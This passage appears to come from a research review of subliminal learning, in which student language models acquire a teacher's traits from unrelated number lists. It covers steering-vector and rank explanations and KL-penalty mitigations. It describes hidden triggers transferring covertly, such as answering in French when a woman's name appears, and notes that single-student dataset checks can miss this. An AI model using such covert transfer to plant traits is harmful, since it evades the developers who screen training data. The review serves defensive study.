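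Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, attribute the transfer to a single direction in the model's activations. The cat prompt shifts the teacher's activations along this direction, and fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's along a similar one. When they removed the shift from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost nothing transferred. Undoing the shift in a trained student removed more than half of the preference. This explanation accounts for transfer from teachers that differ only in their prompt, a case the theorem doesn't cover. It is also compatible with Feng's explanation, since a shift along one direction is a simple change.

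The two groups disagree about what training subliminal learning requires. Blank and colleagues found no transfer under full fine-tuning or with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and concluded that subliminal learning in language models needs low-rank training and an adaptive optimizer such as Adam. They argue that a few LoRA weights with very large gradients dominate SGD's updates and mask the faint signal. Feng and colleagues did get transfer with SGD, using a learning rate of 3 and 100,000 different lists. When they used 10,000 lists repeated 30 times, AdamW produced transfer but SGD did not. Adaptive optimizers therefore seem to help when data is scarce, but they aren't necessary.

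Other evidence suggests that the effect of rank depends on the data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) trained students on 100,000 lists and found that the average gain in the log-probability of answers showing the trait fell only from 3.87 nats at rank 8 to 3.42 at rank 256. In another of Feng's experiments, the teacher's preference came from a vector added to its activations, not from a prompt. Transfer was about equally strong from rank 1 to rank 256, even with 10,000 lists. Restraints seem to matter most when the data carries a weak signal. A developer who checks a dataset by training one test student could therefore miss a preference that the same data would pass on under other settings.

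### More complex traits

*Beyond Owls* (2026) showed that subliminal learning can pass on skills and hidden triggers, not just simple dispositions like a favorite animal. In one test, a student trained on unrelated data learned to count letters with 59.8% accuracy. The best steering vector raised accuracy only from 27.3% to 48.8%, so a single direction doesn't explain everything that transfers.

Feng and colleagues repeated two of these tests at different ranks. One teacher answered in French whenever a question contained a woman's name. This behavior transferred best at ranks 3 to 8, less well at ranks 1 and 2, and not at all under full fine-tuning. Letter counting transferred about equally well from rank 1 to rank 128, but full fine-tuning produced about half as much improvement. If a trait needs several directions, a very low rank can keep part of it from transferring. No one has shown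 how this pattern extends to broad dispositions such as honesty or willingness to refuse.

### Direct KL penalties

Feng and colleagues did not test a separate KL penalty on students trained on number lists, but other researchers did, and their results were closer to the success of KL penalties against emergent misalignment. *Liminal Training* found that small Qwen models acquired the teacher's trait suddenly within the first 10 to 20 steps, and proposed a KL penalty toward the starting model that is strong early and then fades. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate KL penalty suppressed much of the transfer while the student still learned most of its intended task. Applying the penalty only in the first pass through the data gave a better tradeoff than keeping it constant, and applying it only in the last pass gave a worse one.

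In Kitkana and Arora's digit classifier, the fading penalty mostly delayed the transfer. The student learned faster as the penalty weakened, so its accuracy on digits still reached 49%, compared with 55% without the penalty.
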